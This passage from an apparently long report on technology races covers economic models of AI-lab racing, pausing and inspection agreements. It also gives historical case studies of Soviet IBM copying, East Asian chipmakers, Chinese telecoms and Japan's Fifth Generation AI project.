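The experiment's best-supported result, that unsafe play provokes more unsafe play, favours models in which players keep reacting to each other over models in which they choose once. But the experiment tested how people respond to a rival when incentives are simple and known, so it can't show how strongly states would react. Governments decide over years through agencies and companies, and they can negotiate, inspect and threaten. The players also risked only their own money, so one player's accident could not harm a rival, whereas nearly all the arguments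 about AI races depend on the risk of a shared disaster.

### Restraint that a rival can see

If players react to each other, one player's restraint might lead others to hold back too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises a firm's own profits, but also the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where going further would not pay even if the rival stood still. A firm that stops there can therefore count on its rival to stop too. Both firms still go at least as far as a monopolist would.

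This fails when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops may then give up its position long before its rival finds out, and in some equilibria both continue until disaster. In a version where firms suspect that their rival might never stop, enough suspicion makes every equilibrium end in disaster. Faster detection usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can hurt, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

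*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm at full speed, and risk arises only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Whether the firms pace themselves depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low and the firms start level at the limit of safety knowledge, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing can be equilibria. When the danger is high, racing regardless of circumstances is no longer an equilibrium.

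In the intermediate range, the leader's caution depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one example, the leader starts slightly ahead and exactly at the safety limit. If the follower will also pace itself after drawing level, the leader is better off waiting for it. If the follower will race forever, the leader earns 0.3396 by waiting and 0.3448 by racing, so it races for a gain of 1.5%. In both cases the follower runs at full speed until it draws level, so the leader cannot infer the follower's intentions from its speed while behind.

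A firm that cheats gains a head start from its hidden progress. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed and the firm can conceal its work for six months, the head start equals three months of progress at full speed. When the danger is low, pacing fails however open firms are. In most of the intermediate range of danger, it survives only if the period of concealment is short enough, and when the danger is high enough, it can survive any period of concealment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal work could shorten that period.

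Rapid copying could weaken the motive to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three laboratories that race through the last stretch of development in 18 months, although a common rule would have them take 69. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would slow to the 69-month pace without a rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. A fast follower slows the leader only partway to that pace, because even a few months' lead can be worth a great deal. The follower may also be close enough to pass the leader, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that closeness makes the leader careless.

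### How long an agreement can last

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which a follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, this bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

The alternative is for both to pause and watch each other. Gan models such an agreement with the payoffs below, with the leader's payoff listed first.

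| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In this example, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4. The countries share control equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Both prefer it to a race, but without monitoring each would do better by advancing, whatever the other does.

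Let inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month, and let w be the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The chance that the cheat escapes discovery for that long is e^(−mw), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. A cheat that escapes gets 3.2, and one that inspectors catch ends up in a race worth 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5, which means m ≥ 0.383/w.

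Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most about 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if w is at least 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time is 12 months at the start of the pause. It shrinks as chips accumulate and falls below 6.89 months after month 18.9. From then on, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9.

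Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. Such cheating benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead while it lasts.

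Greater danger does not always make the agreement easier to keep. Gan replaces the 10% and 40% risks with the simulation's own figures, about 2% for a long joint pause and 80% for a race. With these figures, a leader that caught the follower cheating would at first rather stay paused than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond is not credible. The threat becomes credible after about six months of joint safety research, and cooperation can last only from then until month 10.4.

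The follower's own research matters as much as how far behind it is. Gan keeps the follower six months behind and moving at the same initial speed, but changes how much of its progress comes from copying. When copying accounts for 81% of that progress, as in the main example, cooperation can last 18.9 months. At 61% it can last 8 months, and at 41% it can last 2.5. A follower that copies nothing could catch up in six months or less, which is too fast for an agreement to start at this cost of monitoring. Making a rival copy less therefore lengthens the possible agreement only if the rival does not replace the lost progress with its own research.

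## Computers and semiconductors: when copying led to leadership and when it did not

In Gan's model, much depends on whether a follower that copies can also do its own research. The history of computers and chips includes both kinds of follower. The Soviet Union spent the 1970s and 1980s copying IBM's computers, and in 1985 it was still seven to eight years behind. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also started from American technology, but each overtook American companies in one part of the chip industry.

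For Japan and South Korea, that part was DRAM, the memory chip that holds whatever a computer is working on. A 4K chip stores about 4,000 bits, and each later generation (16K, 64K, 256K and so on) stores four times as much as the one before.

| Follower | What it copied | Main channels | How the lag moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, from 1967 | Design of IBM's System/360 | Manuals, smuggled machines, some legal purchases | Seven to eight years for two generations running |
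| Japan, from the mid-1970s | American memory chips | Licences, imported equipment, joint research | Behind at 4K, ahead by 64K |
| Samsung, from 1983 | A 64K memory chip | Licence, engineers recruited in America | About four years in 1983, none by 1992 |
| Taiwan, from 1976 | A chipmaking process | Licence with training | About two generations in 1987, ahead by 2018 |

### The Soviet decision to copy IBM

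In 1951 the Soviet Union completed the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, as Goodman (1979) recounts in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*. But Soviet planners saw computers mainly as calculators for scientists and engineers, while American companies were finding a much larger market in payrolls, stock lists and other office work. In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of small and large machines that ran the same programs, so customers could move to a bigger computer without rewriting their software. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970, while Soviet factories probably made no more than 1,000 machines of the rival Ural-10 family.

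In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended using IBM's design for a new family of computers called Ryad. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, written by one of Ryad's chief designers, explains that the main attraction was software. The commission's chairman reported in 1969 that the Soviet stock of programs was about where the American stock had been in 1960. A machine that could run IBM's programs would make up much of that difference at once.

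It also looked feasible. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers* that ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated IBM manuals. British and German companies made machines similar to IBM's and might have sold licences for them. But the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time, and political conflicts made Western deals unreliable.

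The engineers had manuals and, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977), an unknown number of System/360 machines that the Soviet Union had secretly acquired in the mid-to-late 1960s. The RYAD programme eventually employed 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 other workers in six countries. A Soviet planning official had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000 computers for 1971–75, but the factories delivered about 1,700. Most were small models that ran slower than planned and had about a quarter of the intended memory.

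The first Ryad generation reached customers seven to eight years after the IBM machines it copied. The second, based on IBM's System/370, lagged by at least as much, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). The agency thought the real lag was about four years longer after accounting for quantity, quality and price.

### Why a finished design was hard to copy

The top layer of System/360 was its instruction set, the list of operations that a program could call on. In most models the next layer was microcode, which broke each instruction into steps for the circuits. The lowest layers were the circuits and the factory processes that produced them. Soviet engineers could learn the instruction set from books, but they had trouble with the lower layers, as the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) describes in detail.

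IBM had written its microcode for the timing of its own circuits. Ryad used a different kind of circuit that ran at different speeds, so the microcode was practically useless and the engineers had to write new versions. They may have tried IBM's microcode first, which would help explain why the earliest machines failed. They imitated a Texas Instruments series for the circuits, and their early circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. American factories kept these circuits fast by adding gold to selected parts of the chip. Soviet factories apparently could not do that reliably, so the designers added an extra transistor instead.

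Published research could also mislead. Western articles praised circuit boards with many layers, and the designers of one large Ryad model used 12. American designers typically used no more than four in comparable boards, because they had found that boards with more layers too often came out faulty.

Western experts judged that adapting IBM's operating systems took the Soviet bloc about as long as IBM had needed to write them. East Germany tried to copy the hardware more literally, and spent at least 7,000 person-years dismantling, measuring and analysing it before production prototypes were ready. These efforts saved little or no time, whereas the average imitator in Mansfield's study saved about 30%.

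To stay compatible, Soviet engineers then had to wait for IBM to reveal each new generation before they could start on their own. An original improvement might stop IBM's programs from running, which would defeat the purpose of the project. The CIA expected the copying to become harder as IBM moved more of its operating software into proprietary microcode. In terms of Gan's equation, Soviet general-purpose computing came close to pure diffusion, so one would expect its lag to stay the same, as it did for two generations.

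Goodman points out that the American company RCA was the first to copy System/360 and that Japanese companies did so most successfully. These companies wanted to win customers from IBM, so their machines had to be cheaper or faster than IBM's. Fujitsu also had help from Amdahl, a company founded by the chief architect of System/360. The Soviet Union copied the same design, but it lacked competitive factories, and its customers could not buy from another supplier.

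### How much of the lag was due to CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom worked, although some restricted goods got through for as long as it existed. Of its 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports, so a buyer could often obtain American goods through a third country.

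They also find that the Soviet Union wasted much of what got through. Ministries and intelligence agencies bid against each other for the same Western machines. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for one IBM computer.

The Soviet Union could not always make good use of the technology it acquired, and a factory it bought legally provides some of the best evidence. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that the company itself stopped making that year. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5% of capacity. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment.

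Soviet planning rewarded factories for the number of central processors they built and gave much less credit for printers, spare parts or repairs. Goodman found that replacing a faulty part could take a year. One agricultural institute's Ryad computer overheated in a room without air conditioning and ran for three hours a day, against a norm of 15. The government also kept engineers from travelling, which cut off the personal contacts through which practical knowledge spreads. It put the whole programme under military inspection, which according to the chief designer raised costs for everyone, although the defence ministry bought no more than a fifth of the machines.

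*Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) gives the export controls more weight, arguing that they and Soviet policy together widened the gap. In 1967 the United States relaxed its licensing rules for low-performance computers, and within months the Soviet government decided to rely on foreign technology and divert money from its own research. If this is right, loosening the controls caused part of the damage, because the Soviet government expected imports and gave up research it would otherwise have done. Cappiello quotes Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister: "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one." Sulim may not have been criticising copying itself, though, since he had backed the British and German designs over IBM's.

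East Germany had a planned economy and faced the same controls, yet its Ryad model was reliable and ran IBM's operating system unmodified. The CIA attributed this to East Germany's close contacts with West German manufacturers. Better access to Western know-how evidently helped, which suggests that denying that access did some harm elsewhere.

Western export controls probably did the most damage in Soviet factories. Workers wired panels by hand and tested parts with simple voltmeters because they lacked Western production machinery, and the CIA expected that acquiring complete plants or detailed production know-how would narrow particular gaps for a while. It's harder to blame CoCom, which coordinated the controls, for computers that sat idle or repairs that took a year. On the available evidence, Soviet organisation mattered more than export controls, but nobody has cleanly separated their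 effects.

### Japan and the learning curve

By 1975, Japanese chipmakers had spent years licensing American patents and buying American equipment. That year, the state telephone company began a large research project on advanced chips. The industry ministry followed with a project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting many thousands of transistors on one chip. The VLSI project ran from 1976 to 1980 and included Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, with the government paying about 40% of the cost. The companies shared research on common problems, such as printing finer patterns on silicon, but competed on the chips themselves.

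According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, Japanese firms trailed the United States in the 4K and 16K generations of DRAM memory chips and took the lead at 64K, around 1980. Another of the museum's pages, *Advanced Technologies in DRAM*, dates the lead from 16K. The Computer History Museum's timeline entry *1978* credits the leap to the Japanese government's programme and its commercial follow-up. That is plausible but hard to prove, partly because Hitachi had invented an important memory design in 1974, before either project began.

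Manufacturing explains how a follower could overtake so quickly. A chip factory's costs depend heavily on its yield, the share of chips that work. If flaws land at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A works with probability of about

e^(−DA).

With two flaws per square centimetre, 37% of chips measuring half a square centimetre would work. Halving the number of flaws raises this to 61%, which gives the factory 65% more working chips from the same silicon. Engineers find the causes of flaws by making chips and tracing the failures, so they learn faster at a factory with more output.

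Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured this learning in seven generations of DRAM. Costs fell by an average of 20% each time a company doubled the total number of chips it had made. A company learned about a third as much from each chip a rival made as from each chip it made itself, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

Suppose a leader has made 80 million chips of one generation and a follower 10 million. If companies learned only from their own output, the follower's costs would be almost twice the leader's. With the spillovers that Irwin and Klenow found, the follower's costs would be about 30% higher, which a determined company can bear for a while.

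Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation helped little with the next. The benefit was at least marginally significant in only two of the seven generations, so a follower that built its new factory on time could start nearly level with the leader. The two also found no sign that Japanese companies learned faster than others. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied EPROMs, a type of chip that keeps its data when the power is off. He found that experience did carry over between generations, and saw some indication that Japanese companies learned faster.

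Soviet factories had little chance to learn this way. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

### What the United States did about Japan

Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM, left the DRAM business in 1985, as did most other American producers at about the same time. In July 1986 the American and Japanese governments signed a Semiconductor Trade Agreement. Japan accepted an expectation that foreign companies would have 20% of its chip market by the end of 1991, and both governments monitored costs and prices to stop Japanese companies from selling too cheaply. In return, the United States dropped its trade complaints.

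The foreign share reached only about 15% by 1991. The price rules came too late for most American memory makers. When prices rose, American computer companies paid more and Japanese chipmakers earned more. Higher prices also helped Samsung, a newcomer that the agreement did not cover.

The other response was Sematech, a research consortium that the government and 14 American chip companies founded in 1987 to improve manufacturing. It spent roughly $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid just under half. American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993, and Sematech has received some of the credit.

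Irwin and Klenow (1996) call that claim very hard to test, so they examined whether membership changed what companies spent on research. They found that members spent roughly $300 million less. This fits the idea that sharing results saved them from duplicating each other's work. But if sharing was so useful, the companies had good reason to pay for it themselves, which weakens the case for the subsidy. The United States also recovered largely by leading in a different product, the microprocessor, without retaking the one it had lost. Most personal computers used Intel's microprocessors.

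### Samsung and Taiwan

In 1983, Samsung decided to make DRAM. Larger companies refused to license their designs, but Micron, a small American producer that needed money, sold Samsung the design of a 64K chip. Samsung began by assembling chips that Micron had made, then learned to make them itself. It also set up one team in South Korea and another in Silicon Valley that included Korean engineers who had trained and worked in the United States.

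Samsung produced working samples of the 64K DRAM chip about four years after the leaders. The gap shrank to two years for the 256K chip, one year for the 1M and six months for the 4M. Everyone in the industry knew that the next chip would hold four times as much, so Samsung could start work on a new generation before its rivals had finished developing it. It kept building factories when prices collapsed in 1985, and its parent group covered the heavy losses. In 1992 it was among the first to produce a working 64M chip, and it became the largest DRAM maker in the world.

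American companies tried to make copying more expensive. Texas Instruments sued over patents in 1986 and won substantial royalties. In 1992 Micron accused Korean producers, including its former customer Samsung, of selling below cost, but the resulting duties on Samsung were small.

Taiwan's government took a slower route. In 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute licensed a chipmaking process from RCA, which was losing interest in the business. The process was already out of date, but the agreement included training, and about 40 Taiwanese engineers went to RCA's plants to learn how to run it. Their pilot factory opened in 1977 and was soon getting better yields than RCA.

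TSMC grew out of this programme in 1987. The Dutch electronics company Philips was a partner, and Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, ran the new company. Its technology was about two generations behind. Its new idea was to be a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies and sells none of its own. American designers who could not afford a factory became its customers, so American companies paid for much of Taiwan's learning. In 2018, 42 years after the RCA licence, TSMC began mass production of a generation of chips that Intel could not match until the following year. It still depended on foreign companies for its most advanced machines.

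These companies had bought manufacturing methods that they could reuse for the next product, whereas the Soviet engineers had a detailed description of one product and spent much of their effort making unsuitable parts behave like IBM's. The plant in Yerevan shows that the licences alone would not have been enough. Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese companies also had to sell to customers abroad who could compare their chips with everyone else's.

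### What carries over to AI

Every copy of a trained AI model works equally well, so models have no equivalent of chip yield. A laboratory that obtains an open-weight model can run it the same day, without the years of adjustment that IBM's software needed on Ryad. This is one reason to expect AI followers to trail by months, whereas the Soviet Union trailed by years. Chipmakers still have to learn how to raise yields, including those in China's effort to make its own chips since the American export controls of 2022. But China's factories can learn by supplying a large home market, and Soviet chipmakers never had an equivalent.

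Distillation resembles the Soviet approach in that it reproduces what the leader's model does without revealing how the leader trained it, so a laboratory that only distils would have to wait for each new model. Hiring experienced researchers and repeating published experiments are closer to what Taiwan got from RCA, because they leave the follower better able to build the next system. Several Chinese laboratories do both, which makes the Soviet case a poor guide to them. Galeev and Sastry add that China recruits foreign specialists on a scale the Soviet Union never could, sells its technology abroad, and can retaliate by withholding materials such as rare earths.

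None of these leaders slowed down out of caution. The closest example of a leader stopping is the American retreat from DRAM in 1985. Memory chips kept improving on schedule afterward because Japanese companies, and soon Samsung, were designing new generations themselves. If IBM had stopped developing mainframes that year, the Ryad engineers would have had about seven years of IBM's work left to copy.

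## Telecoms: from imported switches to 5G

China's telecoms companies also went from copying to leading. In 1982 China imported all its new central-office switches, the machines that connect one telephone line to another. By 2025 Huawei, a private company from Shenzhen, had almost a third of the world market for telecoms equipment, according to TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector*. In the intervening decades the state also spent years trying to pioneer its own third-generation (3G) mobile standard, which hardly anyone outside China adopted. Many of the same companies took part in both efforts, so following and pioneering can be compared within one industry.

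### Shanghai Bell and the first successful Chinese switch

The Chinese government let foreign manufacturers into its market if they shared technology with state-owned partners. The first joint venture for digital switches was Shanghai Bell, founded in 1983. Emiroğlu's *Catch-up with Generative State* gives its ownership as 60% for a Chinese state company, 32% for a Belgian manufacturer and 8% for the Belgian government. Shanghai Bell began production in 1986, and in 1997 it sold enough switches for five million telephone lines. Siemens, Ericsson, NEC and others set up similar ventures.

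| Share of the Chinese switch market | 1982 | 1987 | 1992 | 1997 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imports | 100% | 89% | 54% | 5% | 0% |
| Joint ventures | 0% | 11% | 36% | 63% | 57% |
| Chinese suppliers | 0% | 0% | 10% | 32% | 43% |

A government institute built a Chinese digital switch in 1986, but it failed commercially. The HJD-04 of 1991 did much better. An engineering institute of the People's Liberation Army developed it with a state telephone factory and Shanghai Bell. The team had worked with a Fujitsu switch, and its new design combined the strengths of that switch and Shanghai Bell's model. The HJD-04 was smaller than the foreign switches, cost about half as much and suited the rural exchanges that foreign companies had neglected. By 1994 it had 16% of the market.

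The know-how then spread to other Chinese companies. Ministries sent engineers to train at the joint ventures, the HJD-04 team advised Huawei and its rival ZTE, and engineers moved to new employers for better pay. ZTE, Datang and Huawei soon had their own digital switches.

Emiroğlu credits the state with this success. In *Testimony of Dan Breznitz* (2012), Breznitz told an American congressional commission that Huawei and ZTE had succeeded in spite of the central government. The government had favoured other companies, including Great Dragon, which made the HJD-04 and later struggled. Both accounts may be partly right, since the ministries helped spread know-how but backed the wrong companies to exploit it. Joint ventures did not always help Chinese companies learn, and Breznitz found that in the car industry they tended to make the Chinese partners more dependent on foreign technology.

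### Why it paid to stay just behind the frontier

Breznitz and Michael Murphree argue that China's strength was "second-generation innovation". Its companies improved and recombined products that others had invented, moving fast enough to stay close to the frontier without advancing it. They learned a great deal from making and installing equipment at scale. The foreign inventors often kept the higher profits, but China gained more of the factories and jobs. Huawei and ZTE began with cheap, rugged versions of foreign technology.

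In mobile networks the strategy took more than a decade to work. Huawei started research on GSM, the European second-generation (2G) standard, in 1995 and installed its first system in Inner Mongolia in 1998. Foreign companies responded by cutting prices. As late as 2007, Huawei and ZTE together had only 13% of the Chinese GSM market, against about 42% for Ericsson, according to *The long march to catch-up* (Li, Capone and Malerba, 2019). The two companies survived by selling to rural provinces and to poorer countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. In 2009, when China finally opened its 3G networks, they took 53% of the domestic 3G equipment market.

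Li and colleagues built a simulation to explain this jump. Domestic companies in the simulation start by selling cheap equipment in a poor market, building up money and skill. They enter the rich market when a new generation of technology arrives and the foreign companies have to start again too. They fail if the poor market is too small, or if the new generation makes their old skills worthless. The simulation was built to reproduce what happened in China, so the fact that it does is weak evidence that these were the real causes. Still, it suggests a limit to the leapfrogging theory of Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, because a follower may need what little experience it has to master the next technology.

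### What TD-SCDMA achieved

A mobile standard is a set of technical rules that lets phones and networks from different makers work together. Companies that own patents on its essential parts can charge everyone else royalties. The Chinese government wanted to avoid these payments and to control what it called core technology. In 2000 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, accepted China's TD-SCDMA as one of several 3G standards. TD-SCDMA alternately sent and received on a single frequency band, while its rivals, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, used a separate band for each.

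The state-owned company Datang led the development of TD-SCDMA, China's own 3G standard, drawing on technology from Siemens. According to *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014), the government provided 700 million yuan for development and reserved almost half of the 3G frequencies for the standard. It also made China Mobile, the largest operator, use TD-SCDMA, although the company preferred W-CDMA. The most damaging measure was to bar all operators from offering 3G until TD-SCDMA was ready. Service began in 2009, eight years after the first W-CDMA network opened elsewhere.

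Customers were slow to adopt the standard, partly because few phones supported it. At the end of 2012 China Mobile had 71% of the country's 2G subscribers but only 38% of its 3G subscribers. The standard did better in 2013, but by then China Mobile was about to launch a fourth-generation (4G) network.

Some of the work on TD-SCDMA carried over to 4G. Its successor, TD-LTE, became one of two modes of the international 4G standard, LTE, and 23 operators in 18 countries had adopted TD-LTE by October 2013. Breznitz adds that China's standards projects helped its manufacturers negotiate lower royalties on foreign technology. *Indigenous digital technology standards for development* (Murphree and Breznitz, 2018) compares four Chinese digital standards and concludes that the benefits depended on how the government combined its support with openness to domestic and foreign contributors.

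So a weak pioneering effort can build some capacity, but it is much harder to credit TD-SCDMA with Huawei's rise. Huawei and ZTE also made W-CDMA and CDMA2000 equipment, and Huawei won its first W-CDMA contract with a European operator in 2004, more than four years before China issued any 3G licences. Even in TD-SCDMA, foreign companies held most of the essential patents. Today's five largest makers of mobile network equipment include Huawei and ZTE, which had kept following the foreign standards, but not Datang, which had put the most into TD-SCDMA.

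### South Korea's bet on CDMA

South Korea had earlier taken a similar risk with better results. It had bought its first-generation mobile technology from abroad. For 2G, most countries adopted GSM, but South Korea worked with Qualcomm, an American company whose CDMA technique no operator had yet proved commercially. A government institute organised the main Korean electronics companies to develop phones, switches and base stations. The government made CDMA the only permitted 2G standard, and Korean operators launched it in 1996.

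CDMA remained much smaller than GSM, with 114 million subscribers against 809 million in 2002, but its market was large enough for Korean manufacturers to grow. By 2004 Samsung had 12.1% of the world's handset sales and LG had 6.7%. Japan had also backed its own 2G standard, but no foreign operator adopted it. Three of the top five handset makers in 1990 were Japanese, but by 2004 the largest Japanese maker had 2.3% of sales.

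Korea's bet differed from China's in ways that probably mattered. CDMA used radio frequencies more efficiently than GSM and sent data faster, so foreign operators had a reason to buy it. Korea also had a partner that understood the technique, and Korea entered early, while China held back its 3G market until its own technology was ready. For the next generation, the Korean government hedged by urging its operators to adopt both leading standards. One success and two disappointments are too few to tell how often such bets succeed, but the Korean case shows that a follower can choose an unproven technique it did not invent.

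### What patent counts measure

Huawei claimed about 2% of the essential patents for GSM (2G), 6% for the European 3G standard and 15% for LTE (4G). Li and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the technological gap was narrowing, which fits Huawei's growing sales. Huawei also ranks near the top in most counts of essential 5G patents.

The percentages are less reliable. Companies declare which of their own patents are essential, and standards bodies generally do not check. A count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as an invention that the whole network needs, and a company can raise its share by splitting one idea into several patents. Breznitz warned in 2012 that Chinese patent totals reflected government incentives and aggressive filing by a few companies, above all Huawei. A rising share is decent evidence that a company has joined in writing a standard, but poor evidence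 of who is ahead or by how much.

### Huawei after the American restrictions

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence before selling American technology to Huawei. In 2020 it extended this rule to chips that foreign factories made with American tools, which cut Huawei off from its main supplier of advanced chips.

Huawei's phone business suffered most. The company lost access to those chips and to Google's version of Android, and in November 2020 it sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) puts Huawei's revenue at a record 891 billion yuan in 2020 and 880.9 billion in 2025. The growth rates it reports imply about 704 billion for 2023, a fifth below the record, though the sale of Honor explains part of the drop. The phone business has since recovered in China. In the third quarter of 2026,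 Huawei's shipments there grew while the whole market shrank by 15.4%, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

Network equipment held up far better. RCR Wireless News' *Telecom equipment market rebounds* reports a 2025 estimate by the market research firm Dell'Oro that Huawei's share of world revenue had risen by about three percentage points since the American campaign began, even though fewer countries were open to it. The home market explains only part of this. TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market* puts Huawei's share in the first half of 2025 at 31% worldwide and 21% outside China, where Nokia had 17% and Ericsson 16%. Huawei gained more share outside China in the first half of 2026. Operators buy far fewer base stations than consumers buy phones, so a stock of chips probably lasted longer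 for network equipment.

Huawei also spent more on research. Huawei (2026) reports spending 192.3 billion yuan in 2025, or 21.8% of revenue, compared with an average of 138 billion a year over the past decade. In the first half of 2026 it spent 121.4 billion, about 26% of revenue. Profit in that half fell by 36% to 23.8 billion yuan, which Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* attributes mainly to research spending and more expensive components. First-half revenue was 467.8 billion, so Huawei will pass its 2020 annual record this year unless second-half revenue falls by about 7% or more from a year earlier.

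Huawei thus lost about five years of growth to the restrictions, which may have led it to do more of its own research, including on AI chips. Few followers could have responded this way. Huawei was already the largest network supplier when the restrictions began, and it had a protected home market and enough profit to pay for the work.

### The race to 5G in hindsight

South Korea and the United States launched commercial 5G networks in April 2019, seven months before China. That lead seems to have mattered little for industry, although American officials and wireless companies had described 5G as a race whose winner would gain jobs, growth and technological leadership. South Korea's Samsung should have benefited from the early launch, but in 2025 it was only the fifth-largest supplier of radio networks, the base stations and antennas that connect phones, behind Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia and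 ZTE.

The market they were competing for did not grow either. Worldwide radio network sales were flat between 2020 and 2025 and are forecast to grow 1% a year until 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc (2026), a professional society's technology blog. Sales picked up in 2026, but Blackman (2026), in *Best RAN growth in five years, but 5G outlook remains flat*, describes the recovery as fragile. China's three operators plan to invest about 260 billion yuan in 2026, down from 353 billion in 2023, and more of it is going into computing, according to *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元* (王, 2026). Equipment sales are a poor measure of what factories or phone users gained from 5G, so the larger economic predictions could still have come true. But it is hard to find a benefit that depended on launching a few months early.

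Shared standards help explain why. Telecoms companies write each new standard together, publish it and license the patents. A company that had built its own 5G two years early would have had base stations that no ordinary phone could use. The leader therefore had little reason to get far ahead, and followers knew years in advance what they would have to build. Because the companies in effect set their pace by agreement, telecoms offers almost no evidence on what happens when a leader slows down alone.

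Even a published standard favoured the companies that wrote it. Japanese manufacturers that had not helped to create GSM paid 6–10% of the price of each handset in licence fees and struggled with details that insiders already knew. Marukawa argues that this advantage later faded because phones began to support several standards. By 2013 China Mobile's 4G phones worked on five kinds of network, so customers lost little if the operator had chosen the wrong one.

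AI laboratories have no common technical standard to wait for, and a model two years ahead of its rivals would be useful immediately. Customers can often switch between AI models cheaply, as they can between mobile networks, which may limit how much money a short lead earns. Cheap switching would not limit a military advantage or a head start in AI research.

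## Earlier AI races: Japan's Fifth Generation project and the deep learning boom

In 1982, soon after Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips, Japan's industry ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for AI. The IPSJ Computer Museum says the name was chosen to suggest "creative and pioneering" technology. Japanese computer makers had done well by building machines that ran IBM's programs, but for this project they had no American machine to copy.

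### A computer built for logic

In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of an ordinary program's list of steps, and the computer finds the steps itself. For example, a computer given the facts that Aiko is Kenji's mother and Kenji is Yuki's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, can infer that Aiko is Yuki's grandmother. With thousands of rules about law or medicine, it might reason somewhat like an expert. *Aim of the Project* shows that ICOT, the institute running the project, expected this kind of inference to be the core of future computing.

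The number of possible chains of rules grows very quickly, so ICOT designed machines with many processors that could follow several chains at once. Dividing up the work was hard because nobody could know which chains would grow until the program ran, so the machine had to keep reassigning work. A weather forecast is easier to divide, since an engineer can cut the map into squares beforehand and give each processor one square.

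The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). They built a series of working machines, an operating system, and programs that proved theorems and reasoned about legal cases. The machines were fast at logic, but hardly anyone bought them.

Cheaper general-purpose computers caught up too quickly. If a logic machine starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary computer of the same price, and ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, the advantage is gone in five years, half the length of the project. Intel could spread the cost of each new chip over millions of customers, while ICOT's machines were nearly one-offs. Rule-based AI also struggled because experts often cannot write down what they know.

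*R&D History of the FGCS Project* explains that ICOT planned each of the project's three stages only after seeing the results of the previous one. But ICOT kept its original commitment to logic programming. Japanese companies had previously been able to wait to see which American design succeeded. As pioneers, they had to choose first, and the market did not want the type of machine they chose.

### What the announcement did abroad

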